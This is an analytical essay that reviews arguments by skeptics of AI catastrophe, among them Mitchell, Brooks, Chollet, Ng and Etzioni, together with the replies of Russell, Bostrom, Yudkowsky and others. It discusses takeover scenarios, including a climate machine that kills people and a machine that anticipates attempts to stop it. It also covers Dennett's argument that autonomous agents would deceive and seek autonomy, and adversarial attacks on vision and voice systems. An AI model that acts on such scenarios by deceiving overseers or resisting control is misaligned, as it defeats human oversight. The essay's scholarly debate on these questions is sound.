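The belief that human-level AI is far off cannot by itself explain so low an estimate over 200 years. Davis gave no probability that human-level AI will arrive in that time, but if it is one half, the chance that such an AI becomes a major problem once it exists must be under 2%. If the probability of arrival is one in five, that chance must be under 5%. Nearly all of his confidence must therefore come from his belief that people could control such a machine. He defended this belief with the points from his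 review and a new example, in which a genius from 2019 is put into a Neolithic village and the villagers can kill him however much he knows. The example assumes that the villagers recognize the danger in time. He made exceptions to his confidence in off switches for machines that people depend on too much to turn off, such as one running the power grid, and for machines that malicious people build to resist being turned off.

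Long also asked Davis whether his views on common sense, and on how hard it would be to give it to machines, drove his opinions about risk. Davis said they informed those opinions, affecting both how urgent the question was and what the real problems were likely to be. Neither Marcus nor Davis came closer than this before 2020 to stating the link between the third step and the fourth, and the link is to urgency more than to the size of the danger.

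He also told Long that two things would change his mind. The first was startling progress towards understanding, such as a program that could answer questions about a story or a film, or the science questions he had collected because people find them easy and computers find them hard. He said this would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder, which is hard to reconcile with the essay of the following month, where understanding removes the worry. The second was evidence that some types of AI system naturally develop a single-minded pursuit of their own goals. He thought this "wildly unlikely, but it's not unimaginable".

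## Melanie Mitchell: no understanding, and no separate superintelligence

Davis thought it would be easy to make a machine moral once it understood human morality. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, went further in 2019 and argued that no machine could become generally intelligent without acquiring common sense and values along the way. This argument doesn't depend on her criticism that neural networks take shortcuts and understand nothing, though people often treat one as following from the other. The criticism gives a reason to worry about the systems of the 2010s, while the argument about values gives a reason not to worry about a machine that nobody had built.

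### Animals and blurred backgrounds

In her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell describes a network that Will Landecker, a graduate student in her research group, trained to sort photographs into those with an animal and those without. The network did well on the test photographs, but Landecker found that it had partly learned to answer "animal" when the background was blurred. Photographers focus on their subject, so an animal is usually sharp against a blurred background, while in a landscape almost everything is in focus. The test photographs had the same pattern as the training photographs, so relying on the shortcut did not lower the network's score.

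Landecker, Mitchell and four co-authors had published a method for finding such cues in 2013, six years before Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the copyright tag. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, distinguish how sensitive a classifier is to an input from how much that input contributed to a particular answer. Take a classifier that adds up two inputs after doubling each:

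$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2$$

The inputs (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both produce an output of 4. In both cases the classifier is equally sensitive to its two inputs, since raising either by 1 adds 2 to the output. But in the first case the inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the first input is responsible for the positive answer, and in the second case the contributions are reversed. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, their method carries such contributions back through a network to the pixels.

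They applied it to a network that told chairs from dalmatians with 94% accuracy. Judging by eye, they found that in 5 of 60 test pictures the network had reached the right answer mainly from the background. In one of these, they could not work out why the background suggested a chair. They asked whether a high score on this widely used set of pictures showed that a system could recognize objects or only that it had learned background cues. Their own network relied mostly on the objects. The animal network also relied on blur only "in part", so both examples show networks combining a shortcut with relevant evidence.

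### The barrier of meaning

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), Mitchell drew the broader conclusion that the AI programs she discussed do not "in any humanlike way" understand what they take in or put out. The *New York Times* had first published the essay in November 2018. Its title borrows a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell's phone had transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat", and Google Translate had mistaken a pig's pen for a writing pen. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a living-room photograph, vision programs misidentified other objects in the room. Mitchell also cited the altered Breakout games and the misleading sentences in reading tests that Marcus had used.

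Mitchell used "understanding" to mean a broad intuitive knowledge of how the world works and of what other creatures, especially people, want and are likely to do. She also meant the ability to generalize, form abstract concepts and make analogies, which lets people adapt old concepts to new situations. Her research group later tested language models for this ability.

Mitchell acknowledged that the definition of understanding remained loose. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), she summarized an October 2018 workshop where thirty researchers from AI, psychology, philosophy and other fields discussed the question. They agreed with the intuition that machines lacked understanding but called the term ill-defined, and instead listed things that accompany it in people and animals, including an early grasp of objects and causes, models of how events bring each other about, and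 awareness of one's own thinking. One participant proposed a test for the concept "jump". A machine that has it should jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling and jump gently near people.

A test like this is much harder to pass with a single cue than a fixed set of questions is. The workshop discussed the Winograd schemas, questions about what a pronoun refers to, which their inventors had designed to keep out "cheap tricks". Researchers later found subtle statistical cues in them. One participant thought that any fixed challenge was likely to contain such tricks. If so, a high score can never prove understanding by itself. A low score can't prove a lack of understanding either, as the dogs that failed the hidden-treat test showed, and Mitchell's examples were all failures. A translator that gets "pen" wrong has not used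 the pig to work out the meaning, but it may still use context in other cases.

In her essay, Mitchell was more confident about the future than this evidence allowed. She quoted a prediction by Shane Legg of DeepMind that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and wrote that she was "certain" it and similar forecasts would fall short. Her reasons were the failures she had listed and the failure of earlier predictions. The poor record of earlier predictions is a good reason to doubt new ones, but it cannot justify certainty that they are wrong. She also thought progress would probably require the field to step back from ever bigger networks and datasets, though by 2020 she was describing this as something researchers still debated.

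Mitchell did see a danger in systems that lacked understanding. She feared that "we will trust them too much and give them too much autonomy" without knowing the systems' limits. An airport system might confuse a passenger's face with a criminal's, or a self-driving car might miss a pedestrian in unusual light. Hackers could put stickers on a stop sign so that a car read it as a yield sign, or hide a command to Siri in what sounded like background music. She quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

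So her first argument leads from shortcuts to more concern about AI. Mitchell called excessive trust "the most dangerous aspect" of AI and contrasted it with other people's worries about superintelligence, but she asserted this ranking without comparing the probability or size of the two harms. Her worry about excessive trust is well supported, and like Marcus's examples of trains and stock trading, it counts against the last step of the skeptics' argument.

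### Common sense as part of the package

In October 2019 Russell published an essay in the *New York Times* in which he imagined a superintelligent climate control system that has the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell answered that month in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, which she partly adapted from her book. She mentioned existing machines only to say that, outside narrow fields such as chess, they were far below human level. She did not discuss shortcuts, benchmarks or the inner workings of neural networks.

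Mitchell argued that Bostrom and Russell were imagining an impossible machine, one that would surpass people in general wisdom and social skills and keep the speed and precision of a computer, yet lack the common sense to see that killing everyone is a bad way to fix the climate. She argued that human intelligence is an integrated system whose parts, including emotions, desires and a sense of self, cannot easily be separated, and she expected the same of a generally intelligent machine. She thought such a machine would develop its objectives along with the rest of its intelligence, rather than have them inserted from outside, because it would be embedded in human society, and that it would pursue them with the "common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist".

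The claim about people has support from psychology and neuroscience. To extend it to machines, Mitchell had to reason from the only kind of general intelligence anyone has seen, which evolved in social animals. But evolution's way of producing an ability doesn't have to be the only way. Airplanes, for example, fly without flapping their wings. Mitchell was candid about extending the claim, writing "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence cannot be isolated from its apparent shortcomings. Her next step was that a machine's objectives would grow out of life in human society. That depends on how its developers build and train it, and she gave no reason to think they would have to build or train it that way.

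Even if Mitchell is right about all of this, the machine would not necessarily be safe. Tyrants have had emotions, desires, common sense and a strong sense of self, and they grew up in human societies. Mitchell's argument gives us a reason to doubt that a machine would destroy humanity by reading an instruction too literally, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine could have humanlike values that are bad.

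She also used an idea from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who had supervised her doctorate. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons perform an enormous number of operations, but the person can't use those operations to add up a grocery bill quickly. A thinking program might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic of the chips it runs on. This was a good guess about language models, which often got sums with large numbers wrong even though their hardware multiplies with great accuracy. But it is a weak limit on what such a machine could do, because the machine could call another program to do the arithmetic, as a person uses a calculator.

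The essay also claims, in a parenthesis, that general AI "will take many decades, if not centuries". Mitchell offered no argument for this. The failures she had collected a year before would have been the natural support, and this is the one place where her two arguments might have connected. They don't depend on each other, though. If values do come with general intelligence, the climate machine is impossible however long general AI takes. Otherwise, the only reason left for calm is her claim about timing.

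She concluded that speculation about aligning a superintelligence "cannot serve as a basis" for real-world AI policy. Earlier in the essay, she had fairly reported Bostrom and Russell's argument that even a small probability of something so dangerous justifies preparing now. She admitted that she couldn't prove her own belief, which leaves some probability that it is wrong. To answer Bostrom and Russell, she needed to show that this probability is too small to matter, or that preparation is useless or costs too much.

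### Four fallacies

Mitchell made both arguments in one paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which may be why readers often treat them as one. In it, she attributes the field's repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment to four mistaken assumptions.

The first is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Journalists and companies called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's *Jeopardy!* winner Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 first steps towards something much bigger. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards real AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. According to Mitchell, machines' lack of common sense keeps blocking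 progress along this supposed continuum.

Mitchell is right that success on one task is not by itself evidence of progress towards general AI, and the history she tells supports this. The monkey analogy does not establish the stronger claim that such successes are not progress. Climbing a tree uses nothing that a rocket uses, but a program's method may carry over to tasks it wasn't built for, and that has to be checked for each program. Deep Blue's chess knowledge was of little use for anything else. GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word, could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Mitchell listed it beside Deep Blue without discussing this difference.

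This was a main complaint in *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a response on the forum LessWrong, where many writers take the danger from AI seriously. The reviewer thought that even game-playing programs generalized a little, since DeepMind had moved fairly quickly from its Go program AlphaGo to MuZero, which also plays other games. The reviewer called GPT-3 "kinda general" and guessed that it was 1% of the way to general intelligence, compared with 0.001% for a chess program. Nobody has a way to measure such percentages, so they are no better founded than the monkey comparison. The reviewer did agree that researchers often mistake a narrow advance for a broad one.

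The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. Machines beat grandmasters at chess but struggled with what a one-year-old can see and do, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Mitchell borrowed Marcus's example of charades, which people find much easier than Go and which no AI of the time could play. People don't notice how complex their own seeing and moving are, so they underestimate how much remains to be done. But if human effort is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, then machines might master some work that people find very hard, such as mathematics, well before they have common sense.

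The third fallacy is the lure of "wishful mnemonics", a term that the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976. He complained that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. Mitchell applied this to benchmarks. Beating people on the "Stanford Question Answering Dataset" does not show that a system can answer questions in general, because the system may have found a shortcut. Earlier in the paper, she traced the brittleness of deep networks to shortcuts, citing Geirhos and colleagues and Lapuschkin and colleagues. That evidence supports caution about test scores.

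The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Researchers in embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on the body, with abstract ideas built on perception, movement and emotion. Mitchell cited findings that the brain structures for thought are closely linked with those for sensing and moving. She had noted a year earlier that these ideas were still controversial. The reviewer replied that even if the body does some of the computing, a machine might need only 2, 10 or 100 times more computation to make up for it. This answers the idea that the body supplies extra processing, but embodied cognition is mainly about where concepts come from. One commenter better explained what a body is for, saying that it lets a child try different things with a block and compare the results. If that is the benefit, a robot arm or a good simulation could provide it.

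Under this heading Mitchell repeated her case against Bostrom and Russell, but softened it. In 2019 she had written that general intelligence "cannot exist" without values and social judgment. Now she wrote that "it's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated". Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describe a talk she gave that March, in which she counted the belief in a "pure" intelligence as a fifth fallacy. They argue more cautiously that it would be too hasty to assume that curiosity, cooperation and the like are mere quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them to some degree. This claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer shows that the climate machine is impossible.

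### Orthogonality

Her opponents rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) traces the idea to David Hume, who held that skill in reasoning about means is compatible with any end. The paper contrasts this view with the hope of the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer that such reasoning might lead to moral insight.

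The standard theory of rational choice shows how the separation works. An agent considers each possible action $a$ and picks the one for which this sum is highest:

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible outcome, $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is how much the agent values $s$. More intelligence improves the estimates of $P$ and widens the search through actions, but it doesn't change $U$. If you replace $U$ with $-U$, an agent with the same forecasts will choose the action the first agent would most want to avoid. The climate machine can therefore know that people don't want to die, but this knowledge is part of $P$ and affects what the machine does only if $U$ gives it weight.

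Russell used this reasoning in *Human Compatible* against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had also argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agreed that the machine might be aware of the trouble. But if its objective leaves out something people care about, damage to that thing does not count as a problem for the machine. Its common sense would even help it, since understanding what people want would let it predict when they will try to stop it.

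Mitchell doubted that $P$ and $U$ are separate in every real mind, and an equation that gives them separate symbols cannot prove that they are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same objection in more detail. It argues that decision theory assumes from the start that knowledge and values are independent, whereas in living organisms the two evolved together because both served survival and growth. It therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This is a reason to think that evolved minds will not have arbitrary goals, but it's less clear that it is good news. Organisms with a drive towards survival and growth regularly eat each other, and Bostrom feared that a machine with almost any goal would acquire a similar drive.

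The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued instead that a superintelligence would be better than people at every kind of reasoning, including ethical reasoning, so it would surely realize that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and would change its goal. Häggström (2021) defended Bostrom against this argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He granted that people seem to reflect on their goals more than other animals do, and that a wild extrapolation might suggest that a superintelligence would reflect even more, but he thought it highly uncertain how far it would do so in ordinary circumstances. Reflecting on a goal is also not the same as giving it up. A paperclip machine could judge a kinder goal only by its present one, and the kinder goal would produce fewer paperclips.

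None of this shows that a dangerous combination is likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of sliding from the claim that almost any goal could in theory accompany high intelligence to the claim that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The first claim is easy to defend, but it doesn't establish the second. It is enough to answer Mitchell's 2019 statement that general intelligence cannot exist without values, because a single possible exception refutes a claim of impossibility. It does not answer the more modest view that intelligence and humanlike values will probably arrive together because of how people build AI.

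Mitchell's LessWrong reviewer suggested in the comments that she might really have meant that, because people produce the training data, it might be very hard to build a machine whose only goal is making paperclips and that has absorbed no human values. This version needs no theory of embodied minds, and experiments on trained systems could test it. Its weak point is the word "absorbed", since a system that learns to predict what people write learns about both cruelty and kindness. The reviewer's main objection to Mitchell was that a paperclip machine would need an accurate model of the world, including people, but would not have to adopt human values.

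### Two meanings of "intelligent"

Russell debated Mitchell in February 2021 on the podcast *The Munk Debates*. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the greatest existential risks people now face. According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She said it would be a mistake to call a machine superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task, because it would lack common sense that even people have. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to define "good" in one objective fixed in advance.

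The listener thought Russell and Mitchell were using "intelligence" to mean two different things. Russell meant the capacity to steer the future flexibly towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something that includes being helpful and friendly. On her definition, which is a reasonable use of the English word, the paperclip machine is not intelligent. This leaves open whether a machine could have the power Russell described without being intelligent in Mitchell's sense. The accounts of the debate do not report her arguing that it couldn't, and her 2018 essay suggests that it could, since it warns about people giving power to machines that lack common sense. She has continued to press her opponents on the definition, complaining in a December 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine that Bostrom never precisely defined intelligence.

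*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the version of Mitchell's argument in the four-fallacies paper. It objects that counting on superintelligence to have common sense puts a dangerous amount of trust in an unknown outcome, and that a machine with perfect common sense and human biases would bring its own risks. Both objections are fair. The survey's complaint that Mitchell gives no direct argument against orthogonality is slightly too harsh, because she quoted the thesis and replied that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a purely rational intelligence. But those sciences study people and animals, so they would probably not contain such support even if a machine of that kind were possible.

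In the debate, the Computing Community Consortium reported, Russell called for a new foundation for AI and said that "we don't know how long that will take and how long we have left". Mitchell's reply to this kind of argument from uncertainty relied on her expectation that general AI was very far away.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who shared much of Mitchell's skepticism, reached a conclusion closer to Russell's. Speaking directly after her at the March 2021 workshop, he too distinguished competence from comprehension, noting that insect larvae carry out tasks whose purpose they do not grasp. According to a summary of the talk by Millhouse and co-authors, he nevertheless advised against building artificial agents that monitor and redirect their own efforts. He argued that such agents would have reasons to withhold information, to deceive and to secure their own autonomy, whatever their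 goals were. He preferred AI that proposes solutions and leaves people to choose among them. Mitchell had listed a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy among the requirements for general intelligence. If she is right, the traits she expected to restrain a machine include some that, on Dennett's argument, would give it a motive to resist control.

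## Other skeptics: too incompetent, too distant, or sure to give warning

Marcus, Davis and Mitchell gave reasons for calm that had little to do with how neural networks pass tests. Other skeptics argued more directly that AI was weak and therefore not dangerous. Some thought such clumsy systems couldn't take over anything, others thought the danger was too far off to work on, and Oren Etzioni thought people would see it coming. Few of them used shortcuts as evidence. The psychologist Iris Berent did draw conclusions about the danger from failures of that kind, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks came close to doing so. François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, used similar failures only to judge what deep learning could do. The rest relied on the simpler observation that every AI system of the time did one narrow job.

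### The car that could not hijack itself

In her *Los Angeles Times* op-ed *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* (2020), Berent took her evidence from Marcus and Davis. When someone asked Siri for restaurants that were not McDonald's, it listed the local McDonald's. Vision systems could fail to recognize a familiar thing in an unfamiliar place, such as a baby on a highway. Berent concluded that AI lacked common sense and that doomsday scenarios were "nowhere in sight". If a Tesla cannot reliably avoid an unfamiliar obstacle, she wrote, it is "hard to see how it would take the initiative" to hijack the car.

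She was surely right about a Tesla in 2020, but her general argument assumes that machines find the same things easy and hard as people do, which Mitchell soon listed as a fallacy. A car's failure to see an obstacle is evidence about that car's vision, but only weak evidence about a different system built to plan or write programs. The danger Russell described also doesn't require initiative, only competence and a badly chosen objective.

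Most of Berent's op-ed explains why people are afraid. People expect an object to move only when something pushes it, and a living agent to move because it wants something. Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner break this rule, so people credit them with minds and then with rebellious intentions, as storytellers did with the golem and Frankenstein's monster. This may well explain why films about robot uprisings are popular, but something people fear for bad reasons can still be dangerous. Berent herself wrote that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She also wanted aggressive regulation of AI because of its threats to privacy, security, democracy and the economy, and worried that improbable scenarios were distracting people from those threats.

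### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted remark of the debate. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said an evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, adding, according to Fortune (2016), that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

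Ng claimed that the danger was centuries away and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. His only support for the first claim was that AI systems were basic compared with human intelligence. The Mars comparison makes the second look obvious, because a planet fills up slowly and the settlers can respond as it does. But he and Bostrom disagreed about whether people would have that kind of time to respond to AI.

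*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), published before Ng made his comparison, called for research to start at once, even though it predicted human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. It argued that making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as dealing with climate change does. On this view, waiting is reasonable only if the time left is longer than the time the work will take, and Ng had an opinion only about the time left.

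He had a stronger case for doubting that anyone could do productive work without a general AI to study, but other skeptics disagreed. The computer scientists Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 2017, thought the danger extremely unlikely, yet praised a recent paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues for grounding safety concerns in real machine learning research and starting a discussion of practical methods.

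### Reasons to think general AI was far away

Ng mostly asserted that dangerous AI was distant, while Brooks argued for it. He thought people saw a machine do something impressive and wrongly assumed that it could do many related things, as a person could. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, described a program that had correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who said that would also know how a baby's parts fit together and where to hold the bottle. The program only gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a baby, and Brooks expected that a grotesque collage of baby parts would fool it. He reported no test of this, but it is the same idea as a shortcut. He ended by calling fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", and compared people who held them to someone who sees a more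 efficient car engine and concludes that warp drives are coming soon.

Two years later, Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, gave the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who describes it correctly can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether you can eat one and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could not answer questions at all. Brooks concluded that people who generalize from a machine's performance as they would from a person's "get things very, very wrong".

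This is good advice about reading a test score, and close to the rule that Geirhos and colleagues later adapted from animal psychology. It removes a bad reason for thinking that general AI is near, but it doesn't show that general AI is far off, and the history Brooks told gives a reason to doubt that it is. In 2015 he recalled that during the thirty years between the backpropagation algorithm and deep learning, many researchers were wrongly sure that backpropagation had no future. He also said that nobody knew how hard the remaining science would be. In 2017 he called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that nobody had predicted, and said that no law determined how often such events would happen.

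Dubhashi and Lappin similarly wrote that progress came in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. They and Brooks used the point against people who extend a curve upwards, and it works well for that. But it also makes it hard to be confident that nothing big will happen soon. Suppose that breakthroughs as large as deep learning arrive at random, once every thirty years on average. The chance of at least one in the next $t$ years is then

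$$P = 1 - e^{-t/30}$$

which is about 28% for ten years and 57% for twenty-five. The thirty years is only a guess based on Brooks's single case, and one breakthrough might not be enough for general AI. Still, a person who believes in unpredictable spurts should find it difficult to also believe, as Brooks did, that AGI was "far, far further away" than other commentators thought.

Dubhashi and Lappin cited no shortcut findings. Their evidence was that nearly all the recent advances had come on narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data, and that no existing program improved itself in the way the danger scenario required. They added that researchers had mapped the nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about its simple brain, so a map of the human brain would not quickly produce a thinking machine. They concluded that the argument for existential risk rested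 largely on "mere logical possibility" and that its probability was "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". Yet in the same paragraph they wrote that AI, unlike climate change or gene editing, was too immature for anyone to assess its risk credibly, which would undermine their own estimate. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the danger was not imminent and nobody could quantify it. They thought job losses a far more substantial threat, citing reports that automation could eliminate up to half of the jobs in some Western economies.

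Brooks also argued that machinery changes slowly, a point that does not depend on how clever AI becomes. New factories still ran on controllers that imitated the electrical relays of the 1960s, some machines ran a version of Windows from 1990, and the US Air Force planned to keep flying bombers from the early 1960s until at least 2040. An AI would have to rewire the world's factories to turn them over to paper clips, and Brooks expected people to be in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which an AI takes over industry in a week. It is much weaker against harm an AI does through software, because, as Brooks also wrote, web companies can release new code at almost no cost and some do so hourly.

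His comparison with horses is less convincing. He pointed out that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than people and have desires of their own, without proving a single theorem about them. But people managed that because they could out-think horses, and Bostrom and Russell worry about a machine that could out-think people.

### Chollet on deep learning and on the intelligence explosion

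Chollet's *The limitations of deep learning*, posted on the Keras Blog in May 2017, offered an explanation of why the systems were narrow. It described a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations. If the training data are points on a crumpled paper ball, with the cats and the dogs pressed together in the folds, training gradually uncrumples the ball until the two kinds lie apart. This works only if the examples cover the paper densely, so a network handles new cases well only when they are close to its training data. Chollet called this local generalization and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations they have never met. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few.

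The distinction is nearly the same as Marcus's between interpolation and extrapolation. Chollet concluded that networks did not understand their input in any human sense, citing captioning systems that wrote absurd descriptions of slightly unusual pictures and a network that labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. He went further than Marcus in thinking that more layers and more data would help only superficially. Even with millions of product descriptions paired with the finished source code, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to turn a new description into a program. He considered programming, the scientific method and long-term planning out of reach for such models "no matter how much data you throw at them".

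By October 2020 Etzioni, another skeptic, was listing software among the remarkable things GPT-3 could write. Chollet was right that a network is a smooth function, but his claim that such a function could not learn to program was a guess about what training would find, although he presented it as a consequence of the geometry. He also pictured a single transformation from the description to the finished code. A language model applies its network again for every word, with what it has written so far as part of the input, so it can build a program in many small steps.

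Chollet did not discuss catastrophic risk in that essay. Later in 2017 he published another, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", arguing against the idea that AI systems would design ever better successors until they far surpassed people. He used no evidence about shortcuts there. He also seemed to take back part of the contrast he had drawn in May, since he now held that human intelligence is specialized too and that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

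Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied with a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

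$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads is one half. After four heads in a row it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. The rule uses no prior information about the coin, but it does well for a coin with any fixed bias, and if the coin is fair it soon settles near one half and does only slightly worse than guessing. It fails to beat guessing only on average over all possible sequences, most of which have no pattern. If every sequence were equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience. Our world has patterns, so one method can be more general than another. A person is more general than the coin rule because a person can also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating. The theorem rules out a mind that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one that is better than people at the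 problems the world contains.

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on surroundings, because children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence and people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains all have much the same size and design, so the differences between people show little about the limits of minds, just as the failure of even the cleverest chimpanzee to build a rocket does not show that people can't. He answered the point about culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which received no human games and surpassed everything people had learned about Go after playing against itself for three days.

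Yudkowsky made the Go example sound stronger than it is. Go has fixed rules, so a computer can play millions of games and determine the winner of each with certainty. A scientist who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait. Yudkowsky saw no sharp distinction between the two cases and asked why anyone should assume one. But the speed of any intelligence explosion depends on how much of science and engineering a machine can practise as it practises Go, which is an open question.

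Chollet's best argument was that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. Science is already such a system, since better tools help scientists make better tools, yet he thought it progressed at a steady pace because each discovery takes more effort than the last. Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially. But he broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been steady, and he blamed bureaucracy, though he put off arguing for that explanation. He also said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

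If Chollet is right about bottlenecks, AI will improve gradually. That would rule out the most sudden of Bostrom's scenarios and give people longer to prepare. But Chollet still expected civilization as a whole to develop superhuman AIs over centuries, and somebody would have to give those AIs objectives too.

### What eighty experts said

*Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a forum post from December 2014, links to an essay Etzioni wrote that month and notes that he had co-written an early paper on AI safety in 1994. His main argument at the time was that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He was right that a machine can be very capable without choosing what to do. That is a good reason to build capable machines that way, but it doesn't guarantee that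 companies will.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

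The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who gave a later date was not worried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom also thought the dates in expert surveys were, if anything, too early, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore climate change as well, and that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

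They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning against certainty, but it is only one case, and many predicted technologies have not arrived.

In his November 2016 reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that people should judge the risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not respond to the objection that his survey had measured the wrong thing.

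The survey question also could not detect the smaller chances of superintelligence arriving early that a cautious person would care about. Someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving within 25 years would still answer "more than 25 years".

Other surveys had covered harm. Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's own survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophe. In another 2016 survey, AI Impacts reported, the median researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would be extremely bad. Nearly half of the researchers wanted more work on safety, while 11% thought it already had too high a priority. These results support Etzioni's claim that most experts did not expect a catastrophe, but contradict his claim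 that few of them saw a threat.

### Canaries

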